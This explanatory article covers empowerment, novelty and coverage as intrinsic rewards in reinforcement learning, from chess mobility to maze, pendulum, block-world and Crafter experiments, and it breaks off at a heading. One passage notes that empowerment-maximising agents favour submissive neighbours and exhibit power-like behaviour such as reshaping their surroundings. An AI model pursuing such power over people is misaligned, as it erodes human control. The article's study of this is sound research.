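# Empowerment, novelty and state coverage as substitutes for lookahead in reinforcement learning

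## Why an agent might keep its options open instead of planning

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. A designer usually supplies the reward, such as points in a game or a bonus for reaching a goal. The benefit of a good choice may come only much later, so the agent has to work out consequences far ahead, and the number of possible futures grows very quickly the further it looks. Some researchers therefore give the agent a substitute for long-term success that doesn't refer to a particular goal. Empowerment rewards the agent for being in situations where its actions make a large and reliable difference. A novelty bonus rewards it for reaching unfamiliar situations, and state coverage measures how widely and evenly its visits are spread over the places it can reach.

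*Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) introduces the idea behind these substitutes for lookahead with an everyday example, owning a corkscrew. Most people would say that it is better to own one than not, even with no bottle to open. They rely on a proxy that is much easier to judge, something like preparedness, instead of simulating the rest of their lives with and without the corkscrew.

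### States, rewards and values in a small room

In a simple example, a robot starts in one corner of a room of ten by ten cells, and a charging socket is in the opposite corner. The robot's position is the *state*. At every time step it takes one of five *actions*: moving one cell north, south, east or west, or staying put. A move into a wall leaves it where it was. It gets a *reward* of 1 when it reaches the socket, which ends the exercise, and 0 at every other step. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action (or probabilities over actions) for each state. The *horizon* is the number of future steps the agent takes into account. Many methods use a gradual horizon, set by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that gives a reward less weight the later it arrives.

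The *value function* gives, for each state, the discounted reward that the agent can expect from there if it follows a certain policy:

V(s) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9 and a policy that walks straight to the socket, the cell next to the socket has value 1, the cell behind it 0.9, and the far corner, 18 steps away, about 0.17. The hard part is getting these values. An agent that already has them needs almost no foresight, since it only has to compare the neighbouring cells and step to the best one.

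The socket reward is *extrinsic* because it depends on success at a task that somebody set. An *intrinsic* reward comes from the agent's own experience or abilities. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2019), in *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, illustrate the difference with one student who does mathematics homework for the grade and another who does it because it is interesting. Empowerment, novelty and coverage are all intrinsic rewards.

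### What lookahead costs

*Lookahead* means working out the consequences of possible action sequences before choosing an action. With five actions there are 5ⁿ sequences of n steps, or 9,765,625 for ten steps and about 9 × 10³⁴ for fifty. The robot in the far corner needs at least 18 steps to reach the socket. Only 48,620 of the 3.8 trillion sequences of that length get there, so a random sequence has about a one in 78 million chance of reaching it. If the robot looks only 17 steps ahead, it learns nothing, because every sequence earns zero.

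These counts exaggerate the difficulty, though. East-then-north and north-then-east end in the same cell, and from that cell on the two routes have the same future. A program can merge them and keep track of states instead of sequences. In open space, with no walls, the difference looks like this:

| Steps | Action sequences | Different cells reachable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 25 | 13 |
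| 5 | 3,125 | 61 |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 221 |
| 50 | about 9 × 10³⁴ | 5,101 |

The walled room has only 100 cells, so a program can use dynamic programming. It works backward, finding the best value of each cell with one step left, then with two, and so on up to fifty. This takes 100 × 5 × 50 = 25,000 small calculations and produces a plan exactly as good as checking every sequence would.

Merging stops helping when there are too many states. Each additional thing that can change multiplies their number, so ten doors that can each be open or shut turn 100 cells into 102,400 states. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) estimated that a typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, which gives roughly a thousand continuations for one move by each side and 10¹²⁰ lines of play over a forty-move game. A machine that checked a million lines a second would need more than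 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. Shannon also estimated that there are about 10⁴³ possible positions, so merging cuts the count by a factor of 10⁷⁷ but still leaves too many for exhaustive calculation.

Othello is a smaller case, with about 10⁵⁸ possible game records and 10²⁸ positions. Takizawa (2023), in *Othello is Solved*, used a supercomputer to prove that perfect play by both sides from the opening position ends in a draw. The proof does not cover every position that could arise. The search examined far fewer positions than earlier estimates had suggested, because alpha-beta search, the method behind most game programs, skips branches that cannot change the result. The difficulty of planning therefore depends much more on how many different states there are, and how many of them a search can safely ignore, than on the number of action sequences.

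### Counting moves in chess and Othello

Shannon's way out was to look a few moves ahead, stop, and score the positions at that depth with a rough formula. Most of the formula concerned material: 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight, 1 for a pawn. Among the smaller terms was

0.1 (M − M′)

where M is the number of legal moves open to White and M′ the number open to Black. Ten extra moves counted as much as one pawn. Game programmers call this quantity *mobility*, and it is the oldest form of the substitute: where the calculation has to break off, the number of available options fills in for the unseen rest of the game.

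In *Statistics for the Chess Computer and the Factor of Mobility*, Slater (1950) used master games to test whether mobility, the number of moves available to a player, was related to winning. In 78 games won by move 40, the winners had a lead in mobility that grew as play went on. In 380 games with material still level at move 20, the difference in mobility at that point rose almost linearly with the eventual result. Mobility was still a weak predictor, since sorting the games by it only cut the misclassification rate to 63 points per hundred, from 89 for random sorting. The correlation also doesn't show how much mobility contributed to the wins, because a player who is already winning for other reasons will tend to have more moves. Slater still thought that a program which maximised its lead in mobility might play a tolerable strategic game.

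Othello was a better test of the idea. Rosenbloom's *A World-Championship-Level Othello Program* describes Iago, which won all eight of its games at an open tournament for programs in January 1981. Iago searched 6.3 moves ahead on average and then scored the position on four quantities, two for how secure its discs were and two for present and potential mobility. In one of those games, against a program called The Moor, Iago was behind by 2 discs to 32 after thirty moves, but The Moor had almost no choice of moves left. Iago kept leaving it only a few moves, all bad, and won by 51 to 13. The player with more discs at the end wins at Othello, yet the number of available moves was a better guide in mid-game than the number of discs.

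The same program also showed the drawbacks of counting moves. In another game, Iago had eleven moves available, and the count treated them all alike even though seven would immediately give away a corner, where discs can never be recaptured. Counting was also slow. Listing one player's legal moves took 3.4 milliseconds per position, compared with half a millisecond for everything else in the formula.

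### Empowerment, novelty and coverage

Chess and Othello programs used mobility, the number of permitted moves, as one term in a calculation aimed at winning. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) turned the idea into an objective of its own, inspired by mobility in Othello, status among chimpanzees and money among humans. Its measure, empowerment, depends on how many distinguishable outcomes an agent can reliably bring about rather than how many moves it has. An agent with a hundred actions that all lead to the same observation has zero empowerment, while one that can reliably force the world into either of two distinguishable states has one bit.

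The mathematics comes from the theory of communication. The chosen action plays the part of a message sent, the later observation is the message received, and the world in between is a possibly noisy telegraph line. The starting point is entropy, the uncertainty about a variable in bits:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and k equally likely outcomes have log₂ k bits. *Mutual information* is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another. For an action A taken in state s and the resulting state S′ it is

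I(A; S′ | s) = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)

The first term grows with the variety of outcomes. The second is the uncertainty that remains even for someone who knows the action, so noise counts against the agent. *Channel capacity* is the highest mutual information that any way of choosing the messages can achieve. Empowerment is the capacity of the channel from actions to outcomes:

Empowerment(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s)

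Here p(a) is the set of probabilities with which the agent might pick its actions. In *n-step empowerment*, A is a sequence of n actions and S′ is the state, or the sensor reading, at the end of it. In most of the early work, the agent fixes the sequence in advance and doesn't react to anything that happens along the way.

A *novelty bonus* needs less machinery. A common form depends only on how often the agent has visited a state:

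bonus(s) = β / √N(s)

N(s) is the number of visits so far and β sets the size of the reward. The first visit earns β, the fourth half of that and the hundredth a tenth. *State coverage* has a natural measure in the entropy of the visits themselves:

H(d) = −Σ d(s) log₂ d(s)

where d(s) is the share of its time that the agent spends in state s. A robot that divides its time equally among all 100 cells of the room scores 6.64 bits, and one that shuttles between two cells scores 1. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) contains a recent use of this quantity, as a measure of how far simulated agents spread over a grid with food in it.

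Empowerment differs from novelty and state coverage, though the three are easily confused because they all involve variety. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that an agent can have high empowerment but poor coverage if it stays in one small area from which it could switch between many states. Conversely, a raft on a random current may drift over the whole lake, collecting novelty bonuses and reaching a high visit entropy, with no control over where it goes.

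### Working out empowerment by hand

Suppose the robot stands in the middle of the room, well away from the walls, and has two steps. Its 25 possible action sequences can end in 13 different cells. Each sequence always leads to the same cell, so H(S′ | A, s) is zero. Empowerment is therefore the maximum entropy of the final cell, which is log₂ 13 = 3.70 bits when all 13 cells are equally likely. According to Klyubin and colleagues, a robot in open space can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells in n steps, and its empowerment is the logarithm of that number.

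The maximisation in the definition affects the result even in this example. Five of the 25 sequences end where they began, while only one leads to the cell two squares north. A robot that picked sequences uniformly at random would therefore visit the cells unevenly, and its actions would carry 3.54 bits of information about where it ends up instead of 3.70. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) calls the most control an agent could have from a state its *potential empowerment*, and the control that a particular way of acting exercises its *effective empowerment*. In the paper's example, a hiker has potential empowerment while staying at the peak of a mountain, where every trail is open, and uses it by walking down different trails on different days.

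In a corner, the robot can reach only 6 cells in two steps, so its empowerment is 2.58 bits. One cell along the wall, it can reach 8 cells, which gives exactly 3 bits. Its empowerment rises to 3.70 bits once it is two cells away from every wall. A robot that follows this reward therefore leaves the corner for the interior, although nobody specified the interior as a goal. Once there, it gets no further direction because the reward is flat.

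Empowerment differs most from plain variety when outcomes are noisy. Suppose a lamp in the room flickers on or off at random at each step, and a button beside it has no effect on the flicker. If the robot can see the lamp, the lamp adds one bit to the variety of outcomes. It also adds one bit to the uncertainty that remains when the action is known, so it adds nothing to empowerment. The button adds nothing either, because the lamp behaves the same whether or not the robot presses it. If the lamp instead stays off until the robot presses the button, and then comes on half the time, a lit lamp shows that the robot pressed it. For a robot that can only press or refrain, this unreliable button gives 0.32 bits of empowerment, while a dependable switch would give a full bit.

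### Where a saving could come from

Computing empowerment still requires lookahead. Finding the 13 cells means following the 25 sequences, or merging them along the way, just as a planner would. Salge and colleagues show how the work grows. In a world without noise, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of reachable states, so merging helps as much as before. In a noisy world, the standard tool is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. It starts with a probability distribution over action sequences, usually uniform, and measures how much each sequence's outcomes differ from the average outcome. It then shifts probability toward the more distinctive sequences and repeats the process until the empowerment estimate settles. Each round covers every sequence, and at ten steps there are 9,765,625 of them for a single starting state. An agent that moves toward higher empowerment also has to compute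 it for the states it might move to. Computing n-step empowerment exactly can easily take more computation than planning n steps toward one known goal.

If an objective takes little computation, there must therefore be another reason. There seem to be three possible ones: it has a short horizon, it is useful for many goals at once, or it moves the computation into training.

The most direct reason is a short planning horizon. The robot in the far corner gains nothing from planning 17 steps toward the socket, but two-step empowerment distinguishes the corner from the cell next to it by checking only 25 short action sequences from each. Empowerment also helps the agent avoid danger. All actions have the same effect for a dead agent, so its empowerment is zero, and a pit within the horizon lowers the score of the cells around it. The agent therefore keeps away from the pit without any explicit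 reward for survival. However, empowerment ignores anything beyond the horizon. An agent that measures two steps gives a high score to going through a one-way door into a large empty hall, even if everything useful is on the side it has just left. Belikov gives a minimal example of how the horizon matters, in which an agent makes two choices, each 0 or 1. The output after the first choice is always 0, and the output after the second is 1 if the two choices differed and 0 if they matched. The agent's empowerment at the start is therefore zero over one step and one bit over two.

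Empowerment saves computation when the agent's task is not yet known, because a planner would need a plan for each possible task, whereas the same map of empowerment applies to all of them. Ji, Levine and colleagues have proved a version of this for worlds with a finite number of states. They show that the potential empowerment of a state sets a lower bound on how well the agent can adapt from it to a reward that it learns about only later. (POWER, the measure of Turner and colleagues, includes the average over possible goals in its definition.) The proof assumes that the unknown rewards favour no direction over any other. If they do, an empowered state may give no advantage. The result also fails in worlds with continuous states, where empowerment can grow without limit while its benefit shrinks toward zero. This might happen, for example, with a machine that can set a pointer to a millionth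 of a millimetre, which gives it many bits of empowerment even though hardly any task depends on them.

Empowerment's generality is a handicap when the goal is known. Salge and colleagues warn that an agent which maximises empowerment will not seek out a desired state of low empowerment. For example, the charging socket is in a corner worth 2.58 bits, so a robot that maximises two-step empowerment would stay in the middle of the room while its battery ran down. It would have a reason to visit the socket only if its state included the battery's charge and its horizon reached the moment at which a flat battery makes all five actions equivalent.

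The remaining option is to do the computation during training. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) argues that exact calculation is impractical in large worlds because it requires solving a hard maximisation at every state the agent might reach. Instead, the agent learns a set of skills, each selected by a code, and a classifier that predicts from the outcome which skill was used. When the classifier predicts well, the skills lead to recognisably different futures, so how well it predicts gives a lower bound on the state's empowerment. After training, the agent can estimate a state's empowerment without searching through action sequences, but the estimate will be too low wherever it has not yet learned what it could do. Learning a value function for an ordinary task reward also moves computation into training, so this saving is not specific to empowerment.

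Updating a visit count takes one addition and no model of the future, so a novelty bonus needs very little computation. But when the unfamiliar region is forty steps away, the agent still needs a plan or a learned value function to get there. Coverage is a property of a long stretch of behaviour, so it cannot be judged from a single step. Both novelty and coverage depend on where the agent has been, while empowerment depends on what it could do next. Salge and colleagues therefore regard empowerment as a complement to curiosity. It picks out good states once the agent knows how its world works locally, but it contains no direct incentive to explore.

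### Control over things and power over others

Control here means the ability to reliably bring about different outcomes by choosing different actions. Power over other agents also requires that those outcomes include what the other agents do or can do. The robot alone in its room has 3.70 bits of control but no power over anyone.

The formula for empowerment treats other agents as part of the environment, like boxes and doors. Belikov considers two agents exchanging messages. If one of them answers each message in a fixed, predictable way, the sender's empowerment rises to the logarithm of the number of possible messages, though the conversation may accomplish nothing. Erratic neighbours lower an agent's empowerment because they add to the uncertainty that remains once its own action is known. An agent rewarded for empowerment therefore does better among others who are predictable or submissive.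 That is a reason to look for domination in worlds with several agents, but a high score does not establish it, because a partner who answers reliably may be losing nothing. Belikov therefore distinguishes an agent's own empowerment from its influence on other agents and from the joint empowerment of a group, and notes that agents which each maximise their own empowerment do not automatically maximise the group's.

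## Exact empowerment in mazes, a pendulum and a block world

The earliest empowerment experiments put one agent in a world small enough for a program to calculate empowerment exactly or almost exactly. Klyubin and colleagues wanted to replace utility functions, the formulas that score how good a situation is for an agent, because a designer normally has to write a new one for every system and task. Homeostasis partly solves this problem for living things by keeping quantities such as body temperature and blood sugar within limits, but evolution still had to find the right quantities for each kind of organism. Klyubin and colleagues proposed that a single formula might work in all these cases if it measured how much an agent can do and perceive.

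Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) also argue in *Keep Your Options Open* that natural selection provides feedback slowly, since a single wrong action can kill an organism and a population can try only a small fraction of the possible behaviours. A measure that the organism could compute from its immediate surroundings would guide it much sooner. For example, a bacterium in a sugary spot lives longer and can reach more places, so a drive toward sugar and a drive toward options would often favour the same actions. This is a hypothesis about evolution, and the experiments test only whether the formula picks out sensible states in simulated worlds.

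### Boxes and mazes

Klyubin and colleagues first placed an agent on an endless grid with the same five actions as the robot in the room. In five steps it can reach 61 cells, so its empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere. They then added a box that fills one cell, and varied whether the agent could push the box and whether its sensor registered the box's position. Five-step empowerment changed as follows:

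| | Box cannot move | Agent can push the box |
|---|---|---|
| Agent senses only its own position | 5.86 to 5.93 bits | 5.93 bits everywhere |
| Agent also senses the box | 5.86 to 5.93 bits | 5.93 to 7.79 bits |

Next to an immovable box, the agent can reach only 58 cells, because the box's own cell and the two farthest cells directly behind it are out of range. Its empowerment is therefore slightly higher away from the box. If the agent can both push and sense the box, its empowerment is higher near the box, because each outcome then combines the agent's position with the box's. From the best starting point, it can reach about 221 combinations. If the agent can push the box but not sense it, the map of empowerment is the same as with no box.

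The researchers used the same formula in all four cases and never had to specify that a movable box is worth approaching. But they did have to choose what the sensor registers, and this determines which kinds of control count as empowerment.

Their maze was a grid of ten by ten cells with walls between some of them. Empowerment was again the logarithm of the number of cells within reach:

| Horizon | Worst-placed cell | Best-placed cell |
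|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 1.00 bits (2 cells) | 2.32 bits (5 cells) |
| 2 steps | 1.58 bits (3 cells) | 3.70 bits (13 cells) |
| 5 steps | 3.46 bits (11 cells) | 5.52 bits (46 cells) |
| 10 steps | 4.50 bits (about 23 cells) | 6.41 bits (85 cells) |

Cells with high ten-step empowerment tended to have a low average distance, in steps, to every other cell. Calculating that average requires a map of the whole maze. The result is weaker evidence for short horizons than it may seem, because ten steps are enough to reach 85 of the 100 cells from the best-placed cell.

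### Whether a short horizon can reflect a whole world

Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv, in *On Preferred States of Agents*, tested the idea on much larger worlds. They treated each possible state of a world as a point in a network and each action as a link to the next state. Their global measure was *closeness centrality*, which is one divided by the average distance to all other states:

C(s) = (g − 1) / Σ d(s, s′)

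Here g is the number of states, d(s, s′) is the minimum number of actions needed to get from s to s′, and the sum covers every other state.

In the robot's empty room, the average distance to the other cells is 9.1 steps from a corner, 6.3 from the cell two rows and two columns in from that corner, and 5.1 from the middle. Two-step empowerment is 2.58 bits in the corner and 3.70 bits in the other two cells. This measure correctly ranks the corner last, but it gives the agent no reason to prefer the middle to the cell nearer the corner.

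The box world gave the same result. Anthony and colleagues listed all 419,121 states that the agent could produce in 30 steps and compared centrality with empowerment over three, five and seven steps. Where the box was within the horizon, empowerment rose closely with centrality. Farther away, empowerment was constant while centrality kept changing. Where the two measures matched, empowerment took much less computation, because a state's centrality depends on its distance to all the other states, whereas five-step empowerment requires at most 3,125 action sequences.

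They also built an artificial network of 400,000 points in which a few hubs had very many links and most points had few. Even two-step empowerment tracked centrality well among the most central points, and three-step empowerment did better. With longer horizons the match got worse, because a few more steps could reach almost the whole network from nearly anywhere. Salge and colleagues describe the same problem in the maze and call it the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods". With a horizon of 100 steps, the agent could reach all 100 cells from any starting point, so every cell would score 6.64 bits and the agent would have no reason to move.

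A useful horizon must therefore be long enough to include something that makes a difference and short enough that not everything is within reach. Anthony and colleagues suggest starting with the shortest horizon and lengthening it until the agent's options begin to differ. This is sensible, but an agent that found small differences nearby would stop lengthening the horizon there.

These results are the most direct evidence that a local measure can replace a longer-range one, but they come from worlds whose rules are much the same everywhere. It is easy to construct worlds where the immediate surroundings don't resemble what lies beyond the horizon, and as of 2013, Salge and colleagues knew of no general account of when they do. The evidence also isn't specific to empowerment, since Anthony and colleagues expected a version of centrality restricted to nearby states to show a similar correlation.

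### The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm

Empowerment in these worlds can be found by counting reachable states because, as in the robot's room, every action sequence has one certain result. If the agent can reach k states, it can make them equally likely by taking one sequence that leads to each and choosing among those sequences with equal probability. Its empowerment is therefore log₂ k bits.

With noise, two sequences may lead to overlapping sets of outcomes, and a count no longer shows how well the agent can steer between them. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm finds the best probabilities by repeated correction:

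1. Give each of the N action sequences the same probability, p(a) = 1/N.
2. Work out how likely each outcome is overall: q(s′) = Σ p(a) p(s′ | a).
3. Score each sequence by how far its outcomes differ from that overall pattern: d(a) = Σ p(s′ | a) log₂ [p(s′ | a) / q(s′)].
4. Average these scores, weighting each by p(a). The average is the current estimate of empowerment.
5. Multiply each p(a) by 2 to the power d(a), rescale the results so that they add up to 1, and return to step 2. Stop when the estimate hardly changes.

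For example, pressing the unreliable button in the robot's room lights the lamp half the time, and not pressing it leaves the lamp off. If the robot chooses each action with probability 0.5, the lamp is lit a quarter of the time. Pressing then scores 0.208 bits, and not pressing scores 0.415 because its result is more predictable. The estimate is their average, 0.311 bits. The correction lowers the probability of pressing to 0.464, which raises the estimate to 0.317. The process converges to a probability of 0.4, where both actions score 0.322 bits and the correction no longer changes the probabilities.

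One correction is enough in a world without noise. For the robot in the middle of the room, step 5 divides each sequence's probability by the overall probability of its outcome. This makes all 13 cells equally likely and raises the estimate from 3.54 to 3.70 bits.

Jung, Polani and Stone (2012) explain in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* that keeping the equal probabilities and skipping the corrections can greatly underestimate empowerment. Suppose that 99 of an agent's 100 actions have the same result and one has a different result. With equal probabilities, the actions carry only about 0.08 bits of information, almost as if the agent had no choice. Its empowerment is 1 bit, because it can reliably bring about either result. The difference matters more over longer horizons. In a small example with a trap, most long action sequences end in the trap. With equal probabilities,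 the agent's effective number of options at one state falls from 2 over one step to 1.14 over five, while the corrected value remains 2.

### Balancing a pole without a task reward

Balancing a hinged pole on a cart by pushing the cart is a standard exercise in control engineering. Klyubin and colleagues gave an agent two actions, a push of 10 newtons in either direction, and no instruction about the pole. The agent calculated the state that each push would lead to and chose the push whose resulting state had the higher ten-step empowerment, measured by the control it would have over the pole's angle. It balanced the pole by looking only eleven short pushes ahead, about two-thirds of a second.

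Beyond a critical angle, the agent's pushes are too weak to stop the pole from falling, and empowerment drops abruptly to zero. Empowerment is up to 0.07 bits higher when the pole leans slightly while swinging back toward the vertical than when it is upright. The agent never exploits this, because its pushes cannot bring the system into those states and keep it there.

Jung and colleagues chose a harder starting point, with the pole hanging straight down from a motor. The motor produces at most 5 newton-metres, but holding the pole out horizontally would take 9.8. The agent therefore has to swing the pole back and forth to build up energy before it can push it over the top. It had five torques to choose from and a three-step horizon, which makes 125 action sequences, each lasting 0.6 seconds at 0.2 seconds a step.

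At each step, the agent predicted the state that each of the five torques would lead to, calculated the empowerment of those states with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, and chose the torque that led to the highest empowerment. It swung the pole up directly and kept it balanced for the rest of the 20-second run. For comparison, the researchers used dynamic programming to calculate the best policy for the explicit goal of getting the pole upright as fast as possible and keeping it there. The two policies produced nearly the same behaviour.

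The likely reason is that the upright position is unstable. Near the top, gravity enlarges small differences, so different torques soon lead to clearly different positions, whereas near the bottom gravity keeps pulling the pole back to the same place. Because motion is smooth, empowerment also rises slightly well before the pole reaches the top, and the agent only has to follow that rise. Dynamic programming has no such local signal and must carry information about the goal back through the whole range of states.

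Jung and colleagues got similar results with two more simulated machines. Three-step empowerment kept a bicycle upright from a wide range of starting angles, and many of the failures began in positions from which no rider could have recovered. The other machine was an acrobot, a two-part figure that hangs from a bar and can apply force only at its hips. Five-step empowerment brought it up into a handstand, but one of its three actions was a ready-made balancing controller that works only very close to the handstand.

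The pendulum result also depends on settings the researchers chose by hand, which affects how general it is. Two different torques almost never lead to exactly the same angle and speed, so without noise all 125 sequences would count as distinct and every state would score 6.97 bits. The researchers added artificial noise to blur outcomes that were nearly the same. Too little noise gives all states nearly the same score, and too much hides the differences between actions. The agent had no task reward, but the researchers tuned the noise, step length and horizon for each machine by trial and error, looking for the shortest horizon that produced the behaviour they wanted.

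They also acknowledge that these tasks suit empowerment. In each, the agent must avoid a state where its actions stop mattering, and the most controllable state happens to be the one engineers want. If the task were to hold the pole at a slant, the agent would still bring it upright.

### An agent that rebuilds a block world

In the maze and pendulum experiments the agent looked for a better state in a world whose layout was fixed. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, gave it the means to change the layout. Their world is a three-dimensional grid inspired by the game Minecraft, in which each position is empty or contains earth or the agent. The agent has twelve actions:

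- four moves, to the north, east, south and west, which also take it up one level if a single block is in the way
- six interactions, one for each neighbouring position including those above and below, which pick up a block if the agent is carrying nothing and otherwise put down the block it has
- destroying the block it is carrying
- doing nothing

The agent can carry only one block at a time. It falls if there is nothing beneath it, but earth blocks stay in place even in mid-air.

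The horizon is 15 steps. Twelve actions make about 1.5 × 10¹⁶ sequences of that length, too many to enumerate. Instead, for each of the twelve states it could move to next, the agent simulates 1,000 random sequences and counts the different positions where it ends up. It uses the logarithm of that count as its estimate of the state's empowerment, and chooses the action that leads to the state with the highest estimate. One decision takes up to 180,000 simulated steps.

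Sampling works because nothing in this world is random. If one sequence reaches a position, the agent knows that it can always get there that way. The chance of finding a position with m samples is

1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

where p is the share of all sequences that end there. With 1,000 samples, the agent has a 63% chance of finding a position that one sequence in a thousand reaches, but less than a 10% chance if only one in ten thousand does. The estimate is therefore always too low or exactly right, and it favours places that the agent can reach in many ways. Salge and colleagues regard this as partly an advantage, since such places are harder to lose. It also means that the agent often overlooks options near the 15-step limit, so its practical horizon is shorter than the nominal one.

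The agent started on five layers of earth in a space of 3 × 3 × 8 positions and acted for 1,000 turns. The experiment compared three bodies: one that could climb, one that could not, and one that could fly. The climbing agent dug down and used the blocks to build staircases, which gave it access to both the upper and lower levels. The flying agent got no benefit from earth, so it removed blocks and destroyed them, clearing a shaft through the middle and often leaving the corners. The agent that couldn't climb usually stayed where it was, because it could never have got out of a hole.

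All three used the same objective, so the differences came from what their bodies could do. At each turn, Salge and colleagues estimated how much empowerment the other two bodies would have had in the same place. The finished staircases were less useful to the flying and non-climbing bodies than to the climber, and the cleared shaft was less useful to the other two than to the flyer. Unlike a good position in a maze, a staircase stays behind when the agent leaves, so another climbing agent could use it immediately.

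**Crossing lava.** In a world of 5 × 6 × 5 positions, a stream of lava separated the agent from most of the space. Touching lava kills the agent, which reduces its empowerment to zero. The agent usually picked up a block one position away from the stream, placed it over the middle of the stream and walked across. Although it had no penalty for dying, it never touched the lava.

Salge and colleagues emphasise that the agent had no plan for a bridge and only ever chose the next action with the highest score. But the scores came from looking 15 steps ahead, which is long enough to pick up a block, put it down and cross. Once the agent is holding a block, some of its random sequences will probably build the bridge and end on the far side, which raises the score for holding a block. The bridge therefore shows that an agent can do without a goal, but it is much weaker evidence that an agent can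 do without lookahead.

**Spreading lava.** In the last scenario, lava began in one corner, above ground level, and spread every five turns. The agent survived in all of about 50 trials, by three methods. Most often it put down a block at the level of the lava and stood on it, sometimes adding small bridges to other blocks. Next most often, it dug a hole, covered it and hollow​ed out tunnels underground without breaking through the ceiling. In other trials it stopped the flow with a dam and a trench. All trials began identically, and the differences came from random sampling.

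The tunnels gave the agent more room than the island did, but it had to pass through a state with very few options to use them. On a small island, it sometimes did nothing more once it was safe, a tendency other empowerment agents share.

Staying alive, gaining access and reshaping the surroundings are all power-like behaviours, and the agent did all three without a specific reward for any. A large penalty for touching lava would also have kept it alive, as Salge and colleagues point out, but would not have given it a reason to dig tunnels or build bridges afterwards. The range of behaviour was still narrow. Only the agent's own position counted as an outcome, so it changed the terrain when that helped it move around and had no reason to build anything else. It could carry only one block, so it never accumulated resources.

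### Cost, missed options and the need for a model

The experiments remained feasible despite the exponential growth in action sequences because they had few actions or a short horizon, because the program could count states directly, or because the agent sampled:

| World | Actions | Horizon | Sequences from one state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 5 | 10 steps | 9,765,625 |
| Pole on a cart | 2 | 10 steps | 1,024 |
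| Pendulum and bicycle | 5 | 3 steps | 125 |
| Acrobot | 3 | 5 steps | 243 |
| Block world | 12 | 15 steps | 1.5 × 10¹⁶, of which 1,000 sampled |

Computation grows even faster in a noisy, continuous world. In the method of Jung and colleagues, the agent compares sample outcomes of each action sequence with the predictions for every other sequence, so the computation grows with the square of the number of sequences. For the pendulum, each additional step would multiply the computation in a round of the algorithm by 25, and doubling the horizon to six steps would multiply it by more than 15,000.

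Some methods reduce the computation needed, but each has a drawback. Salge and colleagues describe one that keeps only the few action sequences that contribute most to empowerment and extends them from their end points. This method can look much further ahead, but it may discard a sequence that would have become valuable later. Random sampling keeps the number of sequences fixed, but the estimate gets worse as the horizon grows, and in a noisy world a single sampled outcome doesn't show what the agent can do reliably. Later researchers trained neural networks to estimate empowerment, including for an agent in the game Crafter.

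Calculating empowerment over a short horizon takes little computation, but it doesn't reflect distant "gateways", Jung and colleagues' term for places that open up new parts of a world. In their example, a taxi on a five-by-five grid can pick up a passenger at one location and drop them off at another. With a three-step horizon, a waiting passenger raises the taxi's empowerment at that location and up to two cells away. Farther away, the passenger has no effect on empowerment, even though the taxi's purpose is to pick up passengers. The pendulum has no gateways, which helps to explain why a horizon of 0.6 seconds was enough. A short horizon can also reveal dangers late. In the block world, 15 turns cover only three advances of the lava, and the agent did little about the lava until it started to take away nearby positions.

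Empowerment can also count options that the agent will never use. The block-world agent that could not climb was able to dig down, so the positions below ground counted towards its score and kept it high. It never went there, because it would have been stuck with fewer options. Salge and colleagues mention a variant that counts only states from which the agent could return.

All these calculations require a model of what each action would do. In the maze, the cart-pole system and the block world, the researchers supplied an exact one. The agent also has to know its current state. On an endless grid with four possible moves, an agent has two bits of one-step empowerment if it knows where it is, but none if it has no idea, because it then can't connect its moves with the positions that follow. An agent with an incomplete model may predict random results in a place only because it hasn't learned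 how things work there. It will then avoid the place as if it were really noisy, and so never learn how it works.

Jung and colleagues showed that the agent can sometimes learn the model as it goes. Their pendulum agent began with almost no knowledge, recorded what each torque did, and updated its predictions every ten steps. To keep it from avoiding unfamiliar states, they raised the empowerment score of any action whose result it could not yet predict well. It reached the upright position after about 250 steps and behaved steadily within three episodes of 500 steps. RMAX, a standard learning method given an explicit reward for balancing, needed between 23 and 165 episodes, depending on how fine a grid it used to divide up the possible states, but then performed the task somewhat better. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of empowerment, because the empowerment agent's statistical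 model generalised from a few examples to similar states, while RMAX treated each grid cell separately and also had to discover where the reward was.

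## A learned empowerment agent in the survival game Crafter

The agents in the maze, the pendulum task and the block world estimated their empowerment by trying out action sequences in a model of their world. This becomes impractical when the world has more than a thousand variables and an action may take dozens of steps to have a useful effect. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji and colleagues replaced the calculation with learning. Their method, Skills Estimate Empowerment (SEE), produced an agent that collects wood, makes tools, fights zombies and builds a kind of shelter in Crafter, although it gets no points for doing so.

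*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced Crafter as a simpler, two-dimensional relative of Minecraft. Every episode takes place on a new map of 64 by 64 cells with grassland, forests, lakes and caves. The player has to eat, drink and sleep, and loses health if it neglects any of these or a monster attacks. It can use wood to build a table, where it can make the wooden pickaxe it needs to mine stone. With stone it can make better tools and a furnace, which in turn let it make iron tools and mine diamonds. More zombies appear at night, so it is hard to survive without a shelter such as a cave.

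The game records 22 achievements, such as collecting a sapling, making a stone sword or sleeping and waking up safely. In Hafner's tests, human experts scored 14.3 points and random play scored 2.1, which corresponds to about three achievements once the penalty for lost health is added back. A player who stands still soon dies, which makes Crafter a better test than games in which an agent can satisfy an intrinsic objective by doing nothing.

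### Two earlier ways to learn empowerment

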